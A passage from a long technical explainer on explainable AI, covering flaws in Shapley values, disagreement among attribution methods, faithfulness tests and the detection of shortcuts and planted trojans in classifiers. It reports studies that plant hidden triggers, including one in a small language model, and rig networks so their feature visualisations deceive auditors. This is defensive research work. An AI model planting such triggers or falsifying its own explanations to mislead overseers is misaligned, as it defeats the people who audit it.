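A separate line of criticism comes from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. They show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a larger value. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a very small example:

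| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row, and all four rows are equally likely references. Once feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant to this prediction. The average output is 0.75. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing feature 2 first instead raises it to 1.25, and then fixing feature 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. Feature 1's Shapley value is the average of its gain and loss, which is 0. Feature 2 gains 0.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

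Huang and Marques-Silva considered only models with yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading feature rankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. These proofs do not show how common the failures are in trained models.

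*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects a possible defence of Shapley values, that importance and relevance are simply different measures. It argues that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still score 0. It adds that researchers had justified Shapley values partly by promising that any feature with no influence would score 0. That promise holds only for features with no influence anywhere in the model. Feature 2 does change the output when feature 1 is 0, and the Shapley value averages over those cases. The arithmetic is correct, but a user who sees a 0 beside feature 1 will wrongly conclude that it didn't matter to this prediction.

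*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the rule that assigns each coalition a value, and proposes simple changes to the SHAP software that partly fix the problem. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces the average output with a test of whether the coalition's features are sufficient for the prediction. If a coalition counts as 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, feature 1 in the example gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

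In the loan model, the applicant's values guarantee refusal only when all four are taken together, so each feature would get an importance score of 1/4. The guarantor now gets a share, but the scores no longer show that the applicant's income took off more points than their debt. The test can also take a lot of computation, because it has to cover every possible value of the remaining features.

### When attribution methods disagree

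Attribution methods can also contradict one another. For the refused applicant, income has a gradient of +2 and a Shapley share of −2. The gradient is positive because more income would raise the score, and the share is negative because the applicant earns less than the reference applicant.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with which sign. The simplest of the measures that Krishna and colleagues built from these answers is

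Feature agreement = features in both top-k lists / k

One study compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

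Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Their formulas would suggest this, because the first pair measures how steeply the output changes, while the second also accounts for how far the feature is from its reference value.

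Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a model that predicted defendants' risk scores. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, but chose gradients multiplied by the input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible, which may not be faithful to the model.

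Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb for resolving disagreements or no way of resolving them. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Even a single method can give conflicting results. The 2026 studies described earlier found that SHAP's rankings can change with the sampling scheme or the random seed.

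*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more closely about them. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The approach also requires a new model, so it can't settle a dispute about a decision a lender has already made. A simpler first step is to check whether the methods use the same reference and explain the same output, then change the disputed feature and rerun the model.

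### Methods that join the families

Counterfactuals can also supply importance scores. Mothilal and colleagues generate a set of counterfactuals for one case and score each feature by the fraction of them in which it changes. If the refused applicant's set contains four counterfactuals, one changing only income, one only debt, one only time in the job and one only the guarantor, each feature scores 0.25. If the set contains only the nearest counterfactual, time in the job scores 1 and the others score 0.

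The scores therefore depend heavily on the search. In German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked only 13th and 18th. DiCE rewards variety, so it tends to change features that a search for the nearest counterfactual would leave unchanged. Scores based on DiCE had a correlation below 0.25 with LIME's and SHAP's on this dataset. Scores based on Wachter's method agreed more with LIME's and SHAP's than with DiCE's.

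Watson and colleagues combine the families in a method called LENS, which reports sets of conditions instead of a score for each feature. It draws altered cases and measures

Sufficiency = share of cases meeting the condition that get the output

Necessity = share of cases with the output that meet the condition

In LENS, necessity measures how many of the ways to reach an output a condition covers, which differs from the definition Mothilal and colleagues use. LENS keeps the simplest conditions whose sufficiency passes a threshold, then reports how many of the ways to reach the output they cover together.

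Suppose the altered cases for the refused applicant are the eight possible combinations of income, debt and time in the job, with each value taken from either the applicant or the reference applicant. Seven lead to approval. "Has the reference applicant's income" is true of four cases, all approved, so its sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is 4/7. The same figures apply to debt and to time in the job, and the three conditions together cover all seven approvals. The applicant learns that any one of these changes would be enough, which the Shapley shares could not show.

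*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) lets the user choose a balance between the two properties. It looks for a small set of features S that minimises

α × |actual output − average output when only S keeps its values| + (1 − α) × |average output when only S is replaced − average reference output|

The search looks only for features that preserve the output when α is 1, and only for features whose removal returns the output to its reference level when α is 0. Values in between can reveal features that either search alone would miss. The result also depends on the reference. If the reference applicant has no guarantor, adding the guarantor to S changes neither term, whatever the value of α.

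## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

When two explanations of the same decision disagree, we need a way to find out which is faithful. For the loan model, we can compare both with the formula. With a large neural network, researchers instead change something, such as the input, the training data or the network's weights, and see whether the results fit the explanation.

### Removing the features that supposedly matter

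*RISE* (2018), a paper on a method for making saliency maps, defined two tests called deletion and insertion. To test a map for a photograph classified as a goldfish by deletion:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. Remove them a few at a time, starting with the highest.
3. Run the model after each step and plot the probability of "goldfish".
4. Measure the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still recommends these tests for checking attributions on tissue images.

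For the refused applicant, removing a feature means restoring the reference applicant's value, and the score should rise quickly because the attribution explains why it is low. If we restore income, then debt, then time in the job, the score rises from 4 to 6, 8 and 9. If we restore income last, it rises to 6, 7 and 9. The test correctly penalises putting income last, but it gives the same result for the other four of the six possible orders and ignores the sizes of the shares. The result also depends on the replacement value. If we set income to zero instead, the score drops from 4 to −4.

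A bigger problem is that an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail on it whichever pixels are missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly managed only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. But a network trained from scratch on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

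They therefore proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger percentages, training five networks each time.

If a method is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks as most important should cause a large drop in accuracy. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. Averaging the gradients without squaring them,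 as SmoothGrad does, didn't help.

Retraining fixes one problem but changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that deletion tests a particular model, whereas ROAR tests a series of new ones and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a lender records income in two columns and the model uses only the first. Removing the first column would ruin this model's scores, but a retrained model could use the second and lose no accuracy, which would make a faithful attribution look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, so they test removing several percentages of the features.

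Blurring an attribution map also tends to improve its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps without using the image or the model, so the blurring couldn't add any information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score on ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases, in 78 of 81.

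This is probably because blurry maps remove whole regions, while speckled maps leave enough pixels everywhere to reconstruct the picture. Song and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds by removing half of each image without using attributions to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. They recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score.

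### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic requirement. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. They tested this in two ways:

- **Random weights:** replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and compare the maps before and after.
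- **Random labels:** shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of the normal network.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from the failed methods barely changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A person looking at such a map would see the outline of a bird and assume that the network had detected it.

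The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the maps stayed similar and the bird remained visible if they ignored the signs. The photograph shows through because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference.

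Later work disputed how much the checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), however, found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, which fits the original results.

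Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a sharper conflict between the randomisation test and a test that alters the image. They replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy, in order of attribution, and measured how the output changed. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, although it had failed the randomisation test. The table combines these results with those of the retraining test.

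| Method | Randomising the weights | Blurring patches | Removing and retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Worse | No better than random |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Worse | No better than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Better | No better than random |

Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. The first is that noisy maps score well on randomisation tests. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, and two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance of about zero. A method that produced random speckles would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which raises their scores.

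The second reason is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass, whatever the upper layers do. Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers of an image network and found that features such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the outputs before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

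A good map should depend on the model's weights, so a map that stays the same when all the weights are random is a strong warning. But the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

### Models with known answers

Researchers can also build a model whose workings they know, as with the loan model, and compare attributions with the right answer. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, tested common attribution methods on small neural networks, setting each network's weights by hand to produce one kind of behaviour. In one network some features cancel others, and in another the weight of one feature depends on a second. The table shows each method's average squared error, where 0 is perfect.

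| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical OR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

All five methods handled the weighted sum, and none was best at everything. Gradient methods did poorly with cancelling features because the cancellation makes some gradients inside the network zero, so these methods assign no importance to either feature.

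Kernel SHAP did worse than Shapley sampling on every network except the one that computes a weighted sum, although both methods estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues attribute this to Kernel SHAP fitting a weighted sum to the network's outputs. But with enough samples, that fit gives the exact Shapley values, so it seems more likely that Kernel SHAP had too few samples.

The methods ranked in a completely different order on text. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, so that word should get all the credit. Removing one piece of text at a time gave the word a 1.000 share of the credit. Shapley sampling gave it 0.669, LIME 0.367, Kernel SHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040. The intermediate points that integrated gradients use don't correspond to any text. In a second version of the model, which responded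 less reliably to the trigger, every method gave the word less than 0.08.

The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on one network because the library applied a correction step in the wrong place. Fixing this reduced the error to 0.

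The right answer in such a benchmark depends on the method chosen to calculate it. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. If we reset the refused applicant's features one at a time to the reference applicant's values, the score would rise by two points each for income, debt and time in the job. Measured against these figures, the Shapley shares of −1.5 for debt and time in the job would each count as wrong by half a point. But the Shapley calculation is correct, and the difference arises because it splits the interaction differently.

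Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network trained on artificial data uses the features researchers intended. Researchers often assume that it does. In one of Lee and colleagues' image sets, for instance, certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, and about half of the attribution fell outside the shape, compared with about 5% when the backgrounds were balanced. The network had learned to use the background, but someone who assumed that it was using the shape would have blamed the attribution methods.

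### Valid counterfactuals can still mislead

A counterfactual needs no such benchmark for its main claim. To check that €10,000 less debt would get the refused applicant a loan, we run the model with a debt of €10,000 and see whether it approves.

The result can be correct and still show little about how the model normally behaves. The loan formula also approves someone new to the job with an income of €200,000 and a debt of €170,000, since 40 − 34 = 6. If a lender had fitted the model to data with no applicants like this, the approval might only be an accident of extrapolating beyond that data.

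The same input can also have many valid counterfactuals. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to turn an image of a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier classified all three results as 7s with high confidence. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, produced by a method called REVISE, looked like a real 7. REVISE uses a second, generative model to keep its images realistic, so its result may reveal more about that model than about the classifier.

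Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two separate standards. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it could have come from the real cases in the target class, and *faithful* if it could have come from what the classifier has learned about that class. To find out what the classifier has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly apply

x ← x − (ε²/2) × ∂E/∂x + ε × noise

where E is minus the classifier's score for the target class and ε sets the size of the step. This resembles feature visualisation with random noise added at each step. They then measure

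Unfaithfulness = average distance from the counterfactual to these generated inputs

Implausibility = average distance from the counterfactual to real cases in the target class

Their own method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual with a low E, and penalises distance from the original and uncertainty about the class. On Californian housing data, with a group of ordinary neural networks as the model, implausibility was 0.58 for REVISE and 1.94 for ECCCo, while unfaithfulness was 3.96 for REVISE and 3.69 for ECCCo. ECCCo's counterfactuals were therefore less realistic but closer to what the networks had learned.

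With networks also trained to model the inputs, REVISE had 0.59 and 1.39, and ECCCo had 0.69 and 1.40. The two standards conflict less when a model represents the data more realistically.

The distinction is useful, but the measurement is less convincing. Ordinary classifiers learn to tell classes apart, not to generate examples, so the generated inputs may be a poor guide to how they classify real cases. On handwritten digits, the unfaithfulness of the five methods ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248 for the simpler network. The calculation also needs gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees.

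### Exact plots of unrealistic inputs

Every point on an individual conditional expectation curve is the model's actual output for some input, and a partial dependence curve is an exact average of such outputs, so in that sense neither can be wrong. Even Apley's misleading curve accurately showed what the decision tree did with combinations of feature values that never occurred, so running the model again would only confirm the curve. The useful check is to count how many real cases lie near each altered one.

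Feature visualisations are further removed from real inputs, because the computer generates the whole image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that its visualisations were unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced a unit, such as one that detects feathers, with a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that occur during optimisation. The circuit passes on the feather signal for photographs, but for artificial images it passes on the signal from a different unit, such as one that detects doughnuts. The circuit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows doughnuts.

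The circuit could also produce any chosen picture, including the Mona Lisa. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

Their second method doesn't need a classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph, so they added units that respond only at those higher levels. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly identical, while the network's accuracy didn't change. Someone who wanted to mislead an auditor could use either method.

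Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, since most networks have not been tampered with. They made pictures for units in the last layer, where each unit detects a known class, and compared the activity these pictures caused with the activity caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Before that rise, the network processed a picture made for "cat" no more like a photograph of a cat than it would process a photograph of a pizza.

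This check covered one network and one method. The newer method VITAL, which copies the activity that real photographs cause in earlier layers, should do better on it.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a better method of drawing the images can't solve the problem completely. Suppose we know exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. We can always guess that any other image gives an activation halfway between the two:

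|activation − guess| ≤ (maximum − minimum) / 2

"Don't trust your eyes: on the (un)reliability of feature visualizations" proves a limit on what we can learn from the two images that activate a unit in a neural network the most and the least. No way of reading them can guarantee a smaller error in predicting the unit's activation on a new image than guessing the midpoint between the maximum and minimum. For any network, another exists with the same two images and the same maximum and minimum, but very different activations in between. In general, we can't even tell whether a new image will give an activation closer to the maximum or the minimum.

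Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect. If the loan model were a weighted sum, the applicant with the highest score would have the highest income, no debt and a guarantor, however large each weight was, so we would learn the direction of each effect but not its size. The guarantee holds only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable, although a known limit on how fast the output can change may allow a rough prediction.

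This result covers the worst case, and feature visualisations may still be informative about many units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with real images.

### The dispute over what "correct" means

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that these tests can't settle whether an explanation is correct, because the field has never properly defined correctness. They say that many methods are simply algorithms, and whatever they highlight counts as important by definition.

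Their main example involves *suppressor variables*, which help a model's predictions without being related to the outcome. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, and so does age, but the disease is equally common at all ages. In a simplified form,

Blood pressure = effect of disease + effect of age

The best model subtracts the effect of age from blood pressure, which leaves the effect of the disease. Age therefore gets a non-zero attribution, although age alone doesn't help predict whether someone has the disease. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence and counterfactuals among the methods with this problem. Deletion and retraining tests don't detect it, because removing age makes the predictions worse.

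One proposal is that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Its proponents don't claim that this is enough to make an explanation correct, but they think most intended uses require it. For example, a doctor who sees age highlighted may take it for a risk factor, even if it has no association with the outcome. Readable models have the same problem, since a simple formula would also contain a weight for age.

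Whether the attribution to age is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Changing only the age on the form changes the model's output, so an engineer deciding which data the model needs should be told that it uses age. But when a patient gets older, blood pressure rises too and the output stays the same, so a doctor looking for signs of disease should not be told that age is one. Haufe and colleagues recognise that users need different information, and they want researchers to start from those needs, state each problem formally, and only then design a method and test it against known answers.

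There are formal definitions for questions about the model alone. One is the logical standard described earlier, under which an explanation must guarantee the prediction. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) applied this standard to three methods, taking into account known relationships between the features. SHAP was mostly more than 80% correct, LIME more than 40%, and Anchor, which explains predictions with short rules, more than 60%. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried to formally define a faithful counterfactual.

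*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) goes further and defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably helps someone understand. Few common methods would meet this definition. Applying it also requires deciding what has to be proved, because a statement can be correct about a model but misleading about the disease, as Haufe and colleagues' example shows.

### The cheapest claims to check

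Checking that a counterfactual is valid takes one run of the model, as does checking a single point on an individual curve. Checking a partial dependence curve with 20 points for 1,000 applicants takes 20,000 runs.

Attributions are harder to check. Two runs can confirm that the refused applicant's shares should add up to −5, but incorrect shares, such as −5 for income and 0 for everything else, would also pass this test. To check how the points are divided, we have to work through all eight coalitions, which is impractical with many features. Even then, we have checked the shares for only one choice of reference.

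A single run can confirm only that the current model would approve this applicant with €10,000 less debt and nothing else changed. To confirm that this is the *smallest* change that works, we would have to rule out every input closer to the applicant's original one. A run also can't show whether the applicant can pay off the debt, or whether the lender's next model will make the same decision.

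## Finding faults in a model

Neural networks often learn *shortcuts*, cues that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that detected pneumonia from markings that differed between hospitals. The test data usually contain the same shortcut, so the network seems accurate until someone uses it elsewhere.

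Suppose nobody intended the loan model to deduct extra points from people new to their jobs. A plot of the refused applicant's score against time in the job jumps from 4 to 6 at two years, which looks odd even to an auditor who suspects nothing. Feature importance gives time in the job a Shapley share of −1.5. That would surprise an auditor who thought the model ignored this feature, but it doesn't reveal the jump. An auditor who already suspects the feature can change the applicant's time in the job from one year to two and see the refusal become an approval. The same change has no effect on an applicant without debt, so the auditor has to test several kinds of applicant.

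### Shortcuts planted in X-rays

Researchers can test explanation methods by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or stripes, or by blurring the background.

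To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the tag that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured

Spurious score = share of these images that move to the tagged class after adding the tag

A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. This is itself a counterfactual test, and it works only if the tester knows which shortcut to add.

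Adebayo and colleagues then computed saliency maps for tagged images and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They counted a visual similarity score of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and a score above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
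| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, and on the dog photographs the maps differed little between the two cases. An engineer who sees a bright tag on a map therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. *Feature salience* (2026), which tested watermarks and differences in lightness, also concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

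An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at a tagged image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on untagged images, and concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. Their figures are less clear, because the maps of the hand X-rays did differ for three of the four methods. The similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. But an engineer usually has only one network and can't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, but it also compares faulty networks with clean ones.

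The blurred background was harder still, and no attribution method reliably revealed it even when the user knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. It then measures how the class score changes as the activity moves in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When the user tested only other concepts, such as the bones of the hand, it gave similar results for faulty and normal networks.

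Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, people who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations gave it a median of 3, whichever of three methods produced them. The explanations made people more cautious, but a neutral rating wouldn't stop anyone from using the classifier. With a warning, the median fell to 2 among people who saw TCAV explanations, and stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad and for a method that lists influential training images.

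### Hidden triggers

Saliency maps can only highlight what is in the image. *Feature synthesis* tools, which include feature visualisation, generate an image that produces a chosen output, so they may reveal a cause that is missing from the user's data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested both approaches on an ImageNet classifier with 12 planted *trojans*, hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong output. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were everyday objects. For example, a pasted smiley face made the network output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork in the photograph made it output "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

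Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools on images with a trigger picture pasted in, and measured how well each tool's map matched the trigger's position. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

Researchers tested whether nine synthesis tools could help people identify the triggers for trojans, without giving the tools any images that contained those triggers. They split 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best tool were right 49% of the time. Those who saw pictures from all nine did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. No tool helped people recognise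 triggers that were styles. Pictures made to activate neurons inside the network also helped less than pictures made to produce the wrong answer, probably because several neurons together detect a trigger.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more with less. These tools do need less, because they work without examples of the fault, but the study tested the two groups of tools differently, so their scores aren't comparable. The task was also easier than a real search because the right answer was among the eight options. Networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find.

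A later competition made the test more realistic by adding four secret triggers, which entrants had to name without a list of options. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One compared the network's sensitivity to named concepts with that of an ordinary ImageNet network, which an auditor could do only with a trustworthy network for the same task. The other, which also beat the 49% record, trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer. The styles remained very difficult to identify.

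Synthesis tools have also found faults that nobody planted. One of the nine searches a large collection of real images for ones that affect the network the way the synthetic pictures do. It found that pasting a cat onto a photograph of an envelope can make a network classify the image as "carton". *DEXTER* visualised the five internal features most active for the class "dog sled", and all five were shortcuts. A catalogue already listed them, so the result confirms that the tool can display shortcuts but not that it can discover them.

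### What data scientists overlook

An open search should be easier with tabular data, because the user can look at a curve and an importance score for every feature. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company try this on census data that the researchers had prepared with six common problems. The participants found 2.5 of the six on average.

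To imitate a mistake in filling in missing data, Kaur and colleagues had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, which put a sharp spike at 38 in the curve for age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. Another saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three participants noticed that the data recorded education twice, which makes each copy seem less important.

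About half of the participants used SHAP with a model made of decision trees. The others used a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Each curve has the same shape as the feature's partial dependence curve and shows exactly what the model does, so the second group's mistakes didn't come from an unfaithful explanation.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe the score axis on a plot explaining one prediction, and fewer than 2% could do so for the plots of single features or overall importance. Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real plots, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and about as willing to deploy the model. People with more experience of machine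 learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

Plots still seem the best starting point for an open-ended search of tabular data, because a strange curve can reveal a problem the user hadn't thought of. Writing down the expected shape of each curve before looking at it might make a spike harder to explain away, but Kaur and colleagues didn't test this.

### Changing the suspected feature

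The most direct way to test a specific suspicion about a model is to change the suspected feature and run the model again. For images, this often requires a generative model. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written instruction. They took scans with no sign of disease, added one condition at a time, and recorded how four existing diagnostic models' predictions for *other* conditions changed.

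All four models responded to conditions they should have ignored. Ark+ showed the least sign of shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that patients with one disease often have others.

This conclusion depends on the edit changing only what the user asked for. Two radiologists checked 800 edited scans and found 93% realistic, but an enlarged heart often appeared without being requested, in 35% to 50% of the scans for most other conditions. So if someone adds a lung mass and the model also predicts an enlarged heart, that prediction may be correct. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that edits may contain changes too subtle for a radiologist to see.

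Unwanted changes in counterfactual images can also mislead people. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained a network to distinguish two kinds of artificial animal by the position of their legs, and arranged the data so that colour and shape also gave clues. They asked 240 people which of five attributes mattered to the network. People who saw counterfactual images were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for people who saw ordinary images sorted by the network's score, a difference that could be due to chance. With counterfactuals, more people noticed the colour clue (82% against 59%), but fewer recognised that the background was irrelevant (79% against 96%), because the generated images changed the background colour slightly.

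Sixt and colleagues could also change one attribute at a time and leave everything else the same. Changing the colour reversed 7.1% of the network's predictions, and changing the background reversed 2.6%, even though the background had no connection with the right answer. Colour pushed the score in a consistent direction and explained 75% of the variation in how the score changed, while the background explained less than 1%. An auditor should therefore record the direction of each change as well as count reversals.

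Counterfactual tests are clearly better than saliency maps for checking a suspected fault, because they measure how the model responds to a change instead of inferring it from a picture. There is good evidence that they work when the edit is exact, as with a hospital tag or a table entry. With generated images, someone has to check the edits before attributing a fault to the model.

### Testing for discrimination

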